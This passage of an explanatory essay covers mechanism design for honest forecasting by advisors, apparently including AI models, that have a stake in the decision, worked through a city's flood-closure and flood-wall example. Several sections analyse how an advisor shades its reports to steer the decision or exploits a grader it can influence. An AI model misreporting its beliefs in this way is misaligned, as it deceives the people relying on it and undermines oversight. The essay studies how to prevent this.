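Every forecast in the range where the slope applies is then too high by the same amount. If the advisor thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, the slope is 2.5. With k = 100 and b = 1, the shift is 0.0125, so an advisor that believes 0.55 reports 0.5625. If the real threshold is still 0.6, the city now closes wrongly only when the advisor's belief is between 0.5875 and 0.60, a window one-eighth as wide as when the advisor knew the threshold.

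This protection weakens as the advisor learns where the threshold is. The advisor can infer something each time the market opens or closes, and anyone who can estimate the city's costs can calculate the threshold of 0.6 directly. Once the advisor has narrowed the threshold to between 0.58 and 0.62, it does best to report 0.62 whenever its belief is above 0.52, which restores most of the original window for misreporting. Boutilier similarly concludes that secrecy reduces the incentive to misreport but can't eliminate it, because an expert that is confident enough about where the boundary lies will still misreport close to it.

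The city could make the uncertainty permanent by deciding at random, with a chance of closing that rises from zero at a report of 0.4 to certainty at 0.8. But it would then sometimes deliberately take the worse action, which would cost an average of about $667 per evening if all beliefs were equally common, even if every report were honest. The distortion under a known threshold costs less, at $500. Randomizing over a narrower range of reports would also cost less, but the chance of closing would rise more steeply within that range, giving the advisor more reason to shade its reports.

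### Deducting the stake from the payment

Boutilier changes the payment instead of the decision. A *compensation rule* pays the advisor a proper score minus its stake in whichever action the city takes. In the example, the city pays the quadratic score and deducts 1 whenever it closes the market. The advisor gains 1 from the closure and loses 1 from the deduction, so only the score affects what it reports.

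Boutilier's main theorem is that a payment makes honesty optimal for an advisor with a known stake if and only if it equals some proper score minus that stake. The cancellation just described proves the "if" direction. For the converse, if a payment makes honesty optimal, then honesty maximizes the expected value of the payment plus the stake. That total depends only on the report and the outcome, so it is a proper score by definition, and the payment equals that score minus the stake.

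Boutilier can describe every such payment because of an older result about proper scores. Each proper score corresponds to a convex curve (one that bends upward) that gives an honest advisor's expected score at every belief. For the quadratic rule with k = 100, the curve is 75 + 100(p − 0.5)². To find the expected score of any report, draw the straight line that touches the curve at that report and take the line's height at the advisor's true belief. A convex curve never falls below these lines, so no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. If the curve bends everywhere, every other report has a lower expected score.

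The table shows the advisor's expected total, including its stake, at three beliefs. The column with a deduction of 0.9 shows what happens if the city slightly underestimates the stake.

| Belief | Honest report | Report of 0.60, no deduction | Report of 0.60, 0.9 deducted | Report of 0.60, 1 deducted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 75.25 | 74.00 | 73.10 | 73.00 |
| 0.55 | 75.25 | 76.00 | 75.10 | 75.00 |
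| 0.58 | 75.64 | 76.60 | 75.70 | 75.60 |

The stake may also depend on the outcome. The barrier seller might gain 1 from closing on a dry day and 3 from closing before a flood, because the latter is better publicity. The city would then deduct 1 or 3, depending on whether a flood came. It can do this only because it learns the outcome whichever action it takes.

A compensation rule also removes the need for secrecy. The city only has to announce the score and promise to deduct the advisor's stake in whichever action it takes; it doesn't have to reveal its threshold. The advisor must be able to check afterwards which action the city took.

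Compensating the advisor for its stake removes its reason to lie but doesn't give it a reason to tell the truth. Suppose the city pays it 1 whenever the market stays open and nothing when it closes, which exactly makes up for the lost closure. The advisor then ends up with 1 whatever it reports. Boutilier shows that this kind of rule is proper but not strictly proper. The payment must also include the score, which makes reporting its true belief better for the advisor than any other report.

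### Getting the advisor to take part

An advisor may prefer to refuse a payment even if it makes honesty optimal. Boutilier distinguishes two conditions. *Weak participation* requires the expected payment for an honest report to be at least zero, whatever the advisor believes. *Strong participation* requires that payment and stake together leave an honest advisor at least as well off as if it had said nothing and the city had taken the advisor's favorite action.

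The size of the fixed fee determines whether weak and strong participation hold. With k = 100 and a fee of 75, an honest advisor's expected total is 100(p − 0.5)². Its expected payment is never negative, so weak participation holds. But at a belief of 0.5, its expected total is zero, and it can get 1 by staying silent if it thinks the city would close the market without a forecast, so strong participation fails. A fee of 74 raises the expected total to at least 1 at every belief, so strong participation holds. With a fee of 76, the advisor would expect to lose money at some beliefs, so weak participation would fail too.

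The more an expert's interests conflict with the city's, the more the city may have to pay for strong participation. Boutilier recommends choosing experts whose interests mostly match the decision maker's or whose stakes are small compared with the decision maker's, or else requiring them to forecast, as an employer can.

How to offset an AI advisor's stake depends on where the stake comes from. If a company holds the stake, a city can deduct money from the company's fee. If the stake comes from the training process, the developer can deduct from the reward. For example, if customers' ratings add 1 to the reward whenever a forecast leads to closing, the developer can subtract 1 in the same cases. A preference for caution that the model already has is harder to offset, because nobody knows how many units of reward it is worth, or whether the model values reward at all.

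### A stake known only roughly

Suppose the city estimates the stake as 0.9 when it is 1. After the deduction, the advisor still has a stake of 0.1. The window is now √(0.1/100), or about 0.03, so the advisor still gains by reporting 0.60 when it believes 0.58, as the table shows. A 10% error in the estimate therefore leaves almost a third of the original window. The cost to the city falls much further, from an average of $500 per evening to $50, because the remaining misreports are the least harmful ones. If the city instead estimated the stake as 1.1, the advisor would report just under 0.60 when it believed anything from 0.60 to about 0.63.

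Boutilier proves in general that if the decision maker knows every part of the advisor's stake to within δ, the advisor can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The gain is largest when the decision maker's estimate is too low for the action the advisor wants and too high for the action an honest report would lead to. If the decision maker always picks the same point in the range of possible values, such as the bottom, these errors partly cancel and the limit falls to δ. Under the quadratic rule, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the report and the advisor's true belief, so a limit on the gain also limits that distance. The report can be off by at most √(2δ/k), or √(δ/k) if the decision maker always picks the same point. With δ = 0.1 and k = 100, these limits are about 0.045 and 0.032.

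Only misreports that change the action do harm. Boutilier therefore suggests a score that penalizes errors steeply near the threshold, especially where the wrong action would be very harmful, and gently elsewhere. This makes better use of a limited budget. However, it weakens the reward for distinguishing a 10% chance of a flood from a 30% chance, a distinction that other users of the forecast may care about.

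The city can't just ask the advisor how large its stake is. Boutilier mentions preliminary results, obtained with Tuomas Sandholm, that a decision maker who always takes the action that looks best can't generally elicit both an honest forecast and an honest account of the stake. In the published version of the paper, he argues that decision makers in an organization normally have some outside knowledge of the stake, because a chief strategy officer will have at least a rough idea of what a division head gains from a new product. For a trained model, the nearest substitute for this knowledge is a set of forced choices at stated probabilities. However, these choices measure the model's interest in closing relative to the city's costs, not the model's score, so they don't directly give the number to deduct.

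These calculations also assume that the advisor cares only about its average payment. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) give an example with the same quadratic rule and k = 100. An analyst who believes a project has a 0.75 chance of success can report 0.75 and receive 93.75 if it succeeds or 43.75 if it fails, or report 0.5 and receive 75 either way. The honest report pays more on average, at 81.25, but a sufficiently risk-averse analyst will prefer the certain 75. A risk-averse flood advisor would likewise shift its forecasts toward 0.5, which could keep the market open on some evenings when it should close. If the advisor's risk aversion is known, a different payment formula can make honest reporting its best choice again.

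According to *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), the quadratic rule can also stop being proper when a forecaster values later payments less. This shouldn't affect the flood forecast, because the city pays at the same time whether the day is wet or dry, so any discount applies equally to both outcomes. It could affect a forecast of whether a dam will fail within ten years, if the city pays as soon as the answer is known.

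### Moving the threshold instead

Often nobody can deduct the stake, because it is not money or because someone else controls the score. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, consider an AI agent that reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed. The agent earns a proper score for accuracy and also gains if a supervisor approves the action. The supervisor can't change the score, only the approval rule.

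Lovén and Tarkoma's solution is to let the advisor exaggerate and raise the bar for acting to compensate. In the flood example, the city would keep its payments the same but close the market only at a report of 0.70 or more. An advisor that believes exactly 0.60 would give up 100 × 0.10² = 1 in expected payment by reporting 0.70, which is just what closing is worth to it. Reaching the bar is worthwhile at any higher belief but not at any lower one, so the city closes the market exactly when the advisor believes the chance is above 0.60, although every belief between 0.60 and 0.70 produces a report of 0.70. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar exists for every strictly proper score, unless the stake is so large that no bar would deter an advisor whose belief is just below the threshold. With k = 100, the largest stake that works here is 16.

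This method tolerates errors in the estimated stake better than a compensation rule does. If the city wrongly estimates the stake at 0.9, it sets the bar at about 0.695 and closes wrongly only when the advisor's belief is between 0.595 and 0.60, a range of 0.005. Under the compensation rule, the same error led to a wrong decision over a range of 0.03.

But the reports stay inflated, which is a problem for anyone else who uses them. The higher bar also works only if the advisor exaggerates as predicted. If the advisor is honest by habit, it will report 0.65 when it believes 0.65, and the city will leave the market open when it should close it. A deduction would do no harm in that case, because the advisor would ignore it. The higher bar is therefore risky with an AI advisor unless the city has evidence that the advisor responds to its stake.

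### When the advisor can influence its own grade

So far, we have checked every forecast against a river gauge, and no report can change the gauge's reading. Many questions people ask AI advisors can't be checked against a measurement like this. Suppose the gauge breaks, and each morning the city asks a language model to judge whether the site flooded, based on photographs, call logs and the advisor's own written report. A persuasive report might now affect the forecast's grade as well as the city's decision.

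Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proposes keeping these two effects apart. The decision maker should use the advice freely, but the advice "must not write its own answer key". Under *settlement factorization*, the city first turns each report into a fixed official record and makes its decision using all of them. It then grades each advisor on evidence that excludes that advisor's own report. ("Settlement" here means working out the payment after the event.)

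In practice, some influence will leak through. Della Penna proves that honesty remains the best policy if

m > D + 2Lε.

- *m* is the honesty margin, the least that an advisor loses in expected score by giving a false report when the grade is fully independent.
- *D* is the most that the advisor can gain, apart from its score, by changing the decision. In the flood example, this is the stake b.
- *L* is the sensitivity of the payment to the grade. For a given report, it is the difference between the highest and lowest payments that the grade could produce.
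- *ε* (epsilon) is the leakage, the largest difference between the probability that the actual grader gives some verdict and the probability that an independent one would.

The factor of 2 is there because leakage can lower the payment for an honest report and also raise the payment for a false one.

The condition needs a clear gap between honest and false reports. If the advisor could report any number, a tiny lie would barely reduce its expected payment, and the margin would be zero. So suppose there are only two kinds of evening, with flood chances of 0.3 and 0.7, and the advisor must report one of these numbers. The score weight is still 100 and the stake is 1. Reporting 0.7 on a 0.3 evening reduces the expected payment by 100 × 0.4² = 16, so the margin m is 16. A report of 0.3 pays 91 if the grader finds no flood and 51 if it finds one, so L = 40.

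With a leakage of 0.10, the right-hand side is 1 + 2 × 40 × 0.10 = 9. The margin of 16 exceeds this, so honesty is guaranteed. With a leakage of 0.25, the right-hand side is 21, the guarantee fails, and the advisor could gain by lying. For example, a grader that leans toward finding floods might find one on 55% of the evenings when the true chance is 30%. An honest report of 0.3 then earns 69 on average, while a false report of 0.7 earns 73, plus the stake. The advisor can gain this way without influencing the grader, by learning what the grader tends to find and shifting its report to match.

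Larger payments can overcome a stake. Suppose the leakage is 0.10 but the stake is 10 instead of 1. The right-hand side is then 18, and the condition fails. If the city raises all its payments by half, the margin becomes 24 and L becomes 60, so the right-hand side is 10 + 12 = 22 and the condition holds. The margin grew with the payments and the stake did not. (If the stake consists of future contracts that grow with the city's budget, this remedy may not work.)

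Larger payments can't overcome a captured grader, because they increase the reward for fooling it in the same proportion as the reward for honesty. With a leakage of 0.25 and a stake of 1, doubling the payments raises the margin to 32 but raises the amount it must exceed to 41, so the shortfall grows from 5 to 9. Della Penna shows that larger payments help only if the margin m is already greater than 2Lε. Otherwise the city has to improve the grading.

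The city can reduce the leakage with random audits. If a hydrologist independently grades a fraction of the evenings, the leakage falls by that fraction. In the failing example, auditing more than a quarter of the evenings is enough. The advisor must not be able to affect its chance of an audit, or it will lie only when an audit is unlikely.

A grader that uses a separate model or prompt may still not be independent of the advisor, because it may receive a summary that the advisor wrote or share the advisor's training and biases. Della Penna also cites evidence that language models favor text they recognize as their own. The city can test for leakage by changing the advisor's report, keeping the decision and the other evidence fixed, and checking whether the grade changes. These tests can reveal leakage, but they can't show that it is very small when the grader has many possible responses.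 The city can get a firmer guarantee by adding a controlled amount of randomness to the grading, so that no single report can change the result by much. The randomness also makes the grade less informative, which reduces the honesty margin.

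## Asking one advisor to forecast the result of each action

The city can check a flood forecast against the river gauge whether or not it closed the market. Most decisions leave a less complete record. Suppose the city can pay for only one improvement to the site, either a permanent wall or removable barriers, and asks the advisor how likely the site is to stay dry all winter with each. The advisor's answers are *conditional forecasts*, meaning forecasts of what will happen if the city takes a given action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of the temperatures that climate scientists project for different levels of air pollution.

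If the city builds the wall, it will never learn how well the barriers would have worked, so it can't score the advisor's forecast for them. This gives even an advisor with no outside interest a reason to lie.

### Steering toward the predictable action

Assume for now that the advisor's developer has no barriers to sell. The advisor believes that the site has a 0.5 chance of staying dry with the wall and 0.25 with the barriers. The figures come from an example by Othman and Sandholm in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Both options cost the same, so the city will build whichever has the higher forecast, and it will pay the advisor a logarithmic score for that forecast. If the advisor is honest, the city builds the wall, and the advisor's expected score is

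0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.69.

If the city builds the barriers, and the advisor was honest about those, the expected score is

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The barriers are worse for the city but better for the advisor, because a likely failure is easier to predict than a 50-50 outcome. The advisor therefore reports a 0.25 chance of a dry winter with the barriers and, say, 0.20 with the wall. The city builds the barriers, which halves its chance of staying dry.

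This lie doesn't lower the advisor's score, because the city will never score the false forecast. An advisor that wanted the market closed, by contrast, had to accept a lower score to push the flood forecast past the threshold. The advisor would not exaggerate the barriers' chances instead, because it would have to report more than 0.5 for them, and a report of 0.51 has an expected score of −0.70. An auditor who compared the advisor's scored forecasts with what happened would find them well calibrated.

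The conflict depends on how likely the options are to succeed. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the outcome is more predictable. If every option will probably succeed, the best option is also the most predictable, and the advisor has no reason to hide it. If every option will probably fail, the advisor scores best when the decision maker picks the option most likely to fail. A doctor who asks for forecasts of several treatments for a usually fatal illness faces this problem.

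The city might try paying only for improvement over an existing forecast, so that an easy question earns the advisor nothing by itself. This creates a different bias, toward the option whose forecast the advisor can improve most. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two software developers. Existing forecasts give A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance, while an expert believes the chances are 70% and 80%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the existing forecast for B was already right in the expert's view. If the expert instead claims that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A and pays the expert for improving A's forecast from 60% to 70%.

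### Why a better formula is not enough

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can make honesty about every action strictly best if the decision maker chooses by a fixed rule with no randomness. In a version of their argument for the flood case, two advisors agree that the wall has a 0.5 chance of success, but one gives the barriers a 0.25 chance and the other gives them 0.20. The city builds the wall after either honest report, so the payment can depend only on the reported numbers and on whether the site stays dry behind the wall. Because the advisors agree about the wall, they also agree on how much each report would pay on average. If one report pays more, the advisor who would honestly give the other report does better by lying. If the two pay the same, neither advisor loses anything by giving the other's report.

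The proof assumes that the city sees only the result of what it built, that its choice involves no chance, and that it wants a positive reward for honesty about both options. It does not assume that the advisor has any outside stake. Relaxing the second or third assumption leads to a remedy that works with a single advisor. (Competition is another remedy, but it needs more than one forecaster.)

### Giving every action a chance

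Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, relax the second assumption. The decision maker chooses by lottery, gives every action some chance, and divides the score by the chance of the action it took. Suppose the city builds the option with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. If the advisor ranks the wall higher, its expected payment is

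0.99 × (wall score ÷ 0.99) + 0.01 × (barrier score ÷ 0.01) = wall score + barrier score.

The chances cancel, so on average the advisor earns what it would if the city could build both options and score both forecasts. With a payment of 1 minus the Brier penalty, an honest advisor earns an average of 0.75 for the wall and 0.8125 for the barriers, or 1.5625 in total. Reporting 0.20 for the wall reduces the total to 1.4725. The low report still makes the city favor the barriers, but influencing the choice no longer helps the advisor.

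Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant with time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will concentrate on those. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and weighting the less likely ones more heavily.

The weights can be large. Usually the city builds the wall and pays the advisor about 0.76. One time in a hundred it builds the barriers and pays a hundred times the ordinary score, or about 94 if the site floods and 44 if it stays dry. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, restate the scheme as contracts that people can trade. A contract that would pay $1 in an ordinary prediction market pays $100 if the decision maker takes an action that had a 1% chance of being chosen.

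The lottery also costs the city money. If a dry winter is worth $4 million, building the barriers instead of the wall loses $1 million on average, so a 1% chance of doing so costs $10,000. The city could cut this to $1,000 by reducing the chance to one in a thousand, but would then have to multiply the score by a thousand. Chen and colleagues show in their earlier paper that the worst-case payment has no upper limit if the chance of taking an action can be arbitrarily close to zero.

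Keeping the promise is a harder problem. Suppose the lottery selects the barriers after an advisor with every reason to be honest has forecast that the wall is twice as likely to work. Officials would have to spend public money on the worse option only because they had promised to. A doctor could not give a patient a treatment that the forecasts had just shown to be useless. If the advisor expects the city to draw again until it gets the wall, the forecast for the barriers goes unscored and the original incentive returns. Chen and colleagues concede that the commitment is "possibly noncredible". The advisor need not know the exact chance of each action being selected, as Wang and Pfeiffer point out, but it must trust that none of the chances is zero.

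The developer of an AI advisor can avoid the lottery during training by using simulations. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests language models on simulated worlds that researchers can split into two copies. They make a change in one copy, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and compare the model's conditional forecast with what then happens there. A developer who trained a model this way could see the result of every action and score every forecast. It is uncertain how well honesty learned in a simulation would carry over to a real river, where the city sees only one result.

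### Giving the advisor a share of the result

The city may need only the right recommendation and a reliable estimate of how well that option will do, rather than an honest forecast for both options. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which payments achieve this when the decision maker always follows the recommendation. They propose giving or selling the advisor shares in the decision maker's result. Each share pays a fixed amount per unit of *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is for the decision maker.

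Paying a fixed percentage of the city's gain, such as 5%, is enough to get the best recommendation from an advisor with no outside stake. But the advisor then earns the same whatever success rate it predicts. To get an honest estimate as well, the city can sell shares at a rising price. Suppose each share pays 1 if the site stays dry, and the price is half the number of shares already bought. The advisor can buy fractions of a share. If the city is going to build the wall, the advisor buys until the price reaches 0.5, which is what it thinks a share is worth. It then owns one share, which cost 0.25 in total, and its expected profit is 0.25. With the barriers, it would stop at a price of 0.25, and its expected profit would be only 0.0625. So it recommends the wall, and the city can infer its belief from the price at which it stops buying.

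The advisor can report a probability r for the recommended option instead of trading. The same scheme then pays it 2r − r² if the site stays dry and −r² if it floods. This is the ordinary quadratic payment plus a bonus of 1 for a dry winter, minus a constant. The bonus is just large enough that the advisor always expects to earn more from an option that is more likely to succeed, even when an option likely to fail would be easier to predict.

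| Payment | Expected payment for honest reports | Expected payment if the advisor reports 0.20 for the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score for the option built | −0.69 | −0.56 |
| Quadratic score for the option built | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Quadratic score divided by the option's chance | 1.56 | 1.47 |
| Shares at a rising price | 0.25 | 0.06 |

If the only possible results are "dry" and "flooded", the city can work out the whole forecast from the expected utility, but with more possible results it cannot. Suppose the wall would certainly let in enough water to do $2 million of damage, while the barriers have an even chance of preventing all damage or allowing $4 million. The average damage is $2 million either way. To learn how likely the $4 million is, the city adds a proper score for the forecast of the damage. A certain result earns a better score than an even chance, so the advisor recommends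 the wall. It would still do so if the wall's damage were very slightly above $2 million, even though the barriers would then be better. A smaller score would only shrink the range of cases in which this happens.

A payment that always produces the best recommendation must therefore pay the same, on average, for all honest forecasts with the same expected utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from extreme cases, such a payment can't penalize a forecast that has the right expected utility but is otherwise false. To see why, suppose two patterns of damage have the same average, and an advisor who believes in one of them reports an even mixture of the two. Averaged over both patterns, this report earns as much as an honest report of the mixture, and so as much as an honest report of either pattern. Under a proper payment, an advisor who believes in either pattern can't expect to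 earn more by reporting the mixture than by reporting honestly. Neither can expect to earn less, because the other would then have to earn more to keep the average equal.

Boeken and colleagues qualify this result by treating correct forecasts and good decisions as separate requirements. They prove that adding a suitably scaled proper score to a share-type payment can make the payment strictly proper. When two actions are almost equally good, the added score may still lead the advisor to recommend the worse one, but the city can limit the loss. If the advisor holds 10% of the result and the score can vary by at most $10,000, the advisor will never recommend an option more than $100,000 worse than the best one. A city that wants to know the chance of a disaster as well as the average damage may find this possible loss acceptable.

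Shares also require the city to measure its result, whereas a score for accuracy alone requires only a record of what happened. If the city's accounts include damage to the market but not to the houses downstream, the advisor gains by recommending whatever keeps the market dry, even if that floods the houses. If the advisor is a trained model, its developer would have to make the reward rise with the city's measured result, and the model might learn to care about the measure in ways the city did not intend.

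### When the advisor also has an outside stake

Now suppose the advisor's developer does sell the barriers. Dividing the score by each option's chance of being chosen makes the advisor's expected score independent of which option the city favors, but the company still earns money only if the city builds the barriers. In their model, Chen and colleagues exclude any such preference for one option over another.

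Because both forecasts now count, lying lowers the advisor's expected score. The advisor loses least by moving each forecast halfway towards the other, reporting about 0.375 for both with the barriers slightly ahead. If the city multiplies the quadratic score by 100, the expected loss is 100 × (0.125² + 0.125²), or about 3.1. The lie raises the barriers' chance of being built from 1% to 99%, so the advisor gains by lying if its stake is more than about 3.2. An advisor with a stake of 1 would not reverse this ranking, but it would reverse the ranking of any two options whose chances differed by less than 0.14. If the city knows the stake, it can also deduct that amount from the advisor's score whenever it builds the barriers, as under Boutilier's compensation rule.

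Shares counteract a stake directly, because the advisor bears part of the harm from bad advice. But the share has to be large enough. Suppose the company would earn $200,000 from selling the barriers, and the city would lose $1 million on average by choosing them over the wall. In units of $100,000, this is a private gain of 2 against a loss of 10. If the advisor holds a fraction f of the city's result, recommending the barriers costs it 10f, so honesty pays only if

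10f > 2, or f > 20%.

The less the bad advice would cost the city, the larger the share needed to prevent it. If the barriers were only $250,000 worse than the wall, the advisor would need a share of more than 80%. If they were less than $200,000 worse, even a 100% share would not be enough. In general, the advisor will recommend its favored action whenever that action would cost the decision maker less than the stake divided by the share. With a 1% share, bad advice could still cost the city up to $20 million. As with large scores, a fixed fee could recover the cost of a larger share, but the company would still have to risk a large sum on the weather.

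Some stakes work like a negative share in the project. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that, when several experts advise, none should be able to sell shares short, which would let them profit if the project failed. A company that repairs flood damage already profits from failure without selling shares, so the city would have to give it enough shares to outweigh its profit from repairs before its advice was useful.

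### What an action causes and what tends to come with it

Even an honest conditional forecast can mislead the city if the advisor treats the city's choice as a clue about something else. Suppose engineers will survey the riverbank after the forecast but before the decision, and are equally likely to find it firm or soft. If they find it soft, officials will be alarmed and build the wall, but if they find it firm, officials will probably decide that the barriers are enough.

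| Survey result | Chance of staying dry with the wall | Chance of staying dry with the barriers | Chance that the city builds the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm bank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Soft bank | 0.2 | 0.1 | 90% |

Whatever the survey finds, a dry winter is twice as likely with the wall as with the barriers, and the average chances are still 0.5 for the wall and 0.25 for the barriers. But if the city builds the wall, the bank is probably soft. Given that the city has built the wall, the chance that the site stays dry is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. For the barriers it is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37. An honest advisor could therefore answer "0.26 if you build the wall and 0.37 if you build the barriers", and an official who took this as advice would choose the barriers.

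*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* describes this as the difference between observing an action and doing it. (*Futarchy* is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to base government decisions on markets in conditional forecasts.) Statisticians write the first probability as P(dry | wall) and the second as P(dry | do(wall)). The two differ when something else affects both the choice and the result, as the state of the bank does here. In an earlier example, from *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, whether Kim Jong-Un was still in power affected both Hillary Clinton's chance of election and the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States. A market's estimate of the risk if voters elected Clinton would then not show how electing her would affect that risk.

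AI forecasters make the same distinction, sometimes without the user noticing. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a US law to pause the training of frontier AI. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused disaster costing over $1 billion if the law passed, and 8% if it didn't. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that Congress would pass it only after some great shock, which would also make such damage likely. It did not expect the law itself to cause disasters. FutureSearch considers the reasoning good but says the model answered the wrong question.

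In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson attributes the problem to new information that arrives after the forecast but before the decision. He discusses a game that another writer ran as an experiment. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Players trade contracts on each coin, and then the organizer reveals which way coin B lands, flips the coin with the higher price, and cancels the contracts on the other. Traders priced coin B far above coin A because they expected coin B to be flipped only if it always landed heads. Anyone choosing a coin before the reveal should still have chosen coin A.

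Hanson's remedies are to forecast immediately before the decision, to let forecasters see what the decision maker knows, or to decide at random. If the advisor sees the survey, it will report 0.2 and 0.1 for a soft bank or 0.8 and 0.4 for a firm one, and the city can tell from either pair that the wall is better. If the city doesn't know when it will decide, it can treat each date as a separate decision, with waiting as one of the options. Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme instead allows for private information by having the advisor recommend an action for each possible survey result. The city then follows the recommendation that applies.

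The question should also make clear that the choice is not evidence. The city could ask: "Suppose the city commits tonight to building the wall, before anyone surveys the bank. What is the chance that the site stays dry until the end of March?" It should then ask the same question about the barriers. FutureSearch tells its forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision maker and to "forecast the outcome under each alternative as a separate hypothetical". The company recommends this only when one identified person is deciding, supplies the relevant context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. It judged the method by reading the forecaster's reasoning, which is weaker evidence than comparing the forecasts with results.

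The wording should also specify which reactions to the action to include. If a wall would lead shopkeepers to keep more stock at the site, a forecast of flood damage depends on whether the advisor counts the extra stock. FutureSearch includes all such reactions by default because, for example, a public grant may attract other donors. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes training a model on questions that mark interventions with the do(...) notation, so that the model doesn't have to infer from the word "if" whether a question is about an intervention.

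One small test suggests that making a question conditional does little by itself to reduce forecast accuracy. *ForecastBench-Sim* gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, and the model's Brier score stayed about the same. When the condition was a real change, a switch of government to a republic, its forecasts became much less accurate. The model seems to have had trouble working out the consequences.

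A well-worded question can still fail if the score rewards a different answer. Suppose the city asks what the wall would cause but scores the forecast only in the winters when it builds one, mostly on soft banks. The report with the best expected score is then 0.26, though the honest answer is 0.5. Dividing the score by the chance of the chosen action corrects this too, provided the city chooses by lottery after the survey, with the chances in the table. Each of the rare walls on firm banks then counts nine times as much as each wall on a soft bank, and the best report for the wall is 0.5 again.

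## Using competing forecasters

With two advisors, the city can always build the better option and still get an honest forecast for it, without using a lottery or giving anyone a share in the result. Rubi Hudson, an economist at the University of Toronto, proved this in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Each advisor earns its own accuracy score minus the other's, so neither gains when the city chooses an option that both find easy to predict. The proof assumes that the advisors know the same facts and care only about their payments. The second assumption might not hold if both advisors come from a developer that sells flood barriers.

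### Scoring one advisor against another

Suppose the city asks advisors A and B how likely the site is to stay dry with the wall and with the barriers. Both believe, as before, that the chances are 0.5 and 0.25. The scheme has four steps:

1. For each option, the city keeps the more favorable forecast and ignores the other.
2. It builds the option with the highest remaining forecast.
3. After the winter, it scores both advisors' forecasts for that option with a strictly proper rule.
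4. It pays each advisor its own score minus the other's. (With three or more advisors, it subtracts the average of the others' scores.)

The payments add up to zero, so the scheme is *zero-sum*. The city can also pay a fixed fee to make the work worthwhile, as long as the fee doesn't depend on what the city builds.

Under the quadratic rule, A's expected payment is the squared error of B's forecast minus the squared error of A's, where a forecast's error is its distance from the true chance.

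| Reports | City builds | A's expected payment | B's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | Wall | 0 | 0 |
| A says 0.20 for the wall, B is honest | Wall | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both say 0.20 for the wall | Barriers | 0 | 0 |
| A says 0.60 for the barriers, B is honest | Barriers | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| Both say 0.60 for the barriers | Barriers | 0 | 0 |

A lone advisor could get the city to build the barriers by reporting 0.20 for the wall, because the city would never score that forecast. If A tries this while B is honest, the city believes B, builds the wall and scores A's false forecast. If both try it, the city builds the barriers, but either advisor could gain 0.09 by telling the truth about the wall. Overstating the forecast for the barriers also fails. If both report 0.60, either can gain 0.12 by switching to 0.25, since the city will still act on the other's 0.60.

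Hudson's proof extends this reasoning to any number of options and advisors. No forecast has a better expected score than an honest one, so an honest advisor can expect a payment of at least zero whatever the city builds. Since the payments add up to zero, every advisor must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. Suppose the city is about to choose an inferior option. If someone has overstated that option, another advisor can forecast it honestly without changing the decision and expect more than zero. Otherwise, everyone has understated the best option, and any advisor can forecast it honestly, get the city to choose it, and expect more than zero. Since an advisor could gain in either case, the city can't choose an inferior option in equilibrium.

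Hudson also proves a converse for *symmetric* scoring rules, which treat all actions, outcomes and advisors alike. Among these, only zero-sum rules of this form can both make the advisors honest about the chosen option and lead the city to the best one. Oesterheld and Conitzer's shares pay more for a dry winter than for a flood, so they aren't symmetric and aren't a counterexample. Hudson concludes that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. Training two advisors separately, each for its own accuracy, won't create them.

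### Options the city doesn't choose

Under this scheme, an advisor has no reason to lie about the option the city rejects, but doesn't always have a reason to be honest about it. If B's forecast for the barriers is bad enough, A can gain by overstating their chance just enough to get them built, because B then loses more than A does. In the example, A would have to report just over 0.5, an error of 0.25, so under the quadratic rule B can report anything from 0 to 0.5 for the barriers without risk. The logarithmic rule penalizes near-certain errors more heavily, so B can't safely go below about 0.08. The limits are tighter when the options are close. If the barriers had a 0.45 chance, the quadratic rule would keep B's report between 0.40 and 0.50.

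The city can get honest forecasts for several options if it chooses among them by lottery, as in Chen and colleagues' scheme. But with two advisors, it can leave out of the lottery any option it would never accept. The city can also pick an option on which the advisors disagree whenever there is one. In theory this makes honesty strictly best for every option, but if the advisors make even slight errors, the city ends up choosing at random.

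Officials may also struggle to ignore the less favorable forecast. If A gives the barriers a 0.6 chance and B gives them 0.25, the city is supposed to believe A under the rules. Hudson shows that a city with two advisors can average their forecasts instead, provided it ranks options by their average value. With three or more advisors, averaging can fail because one honest advisor may be unable to outweigh the rest. The city could then pick one advisor at random and take the option that looks best under that advisor's forecasts.

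A long list of options is less of a problem. With 1,000 possible designs, the city can split the list in half, ask what would happen if its final choice came from one half or the other, keep the better half and repeat. This takes about ten rounds.

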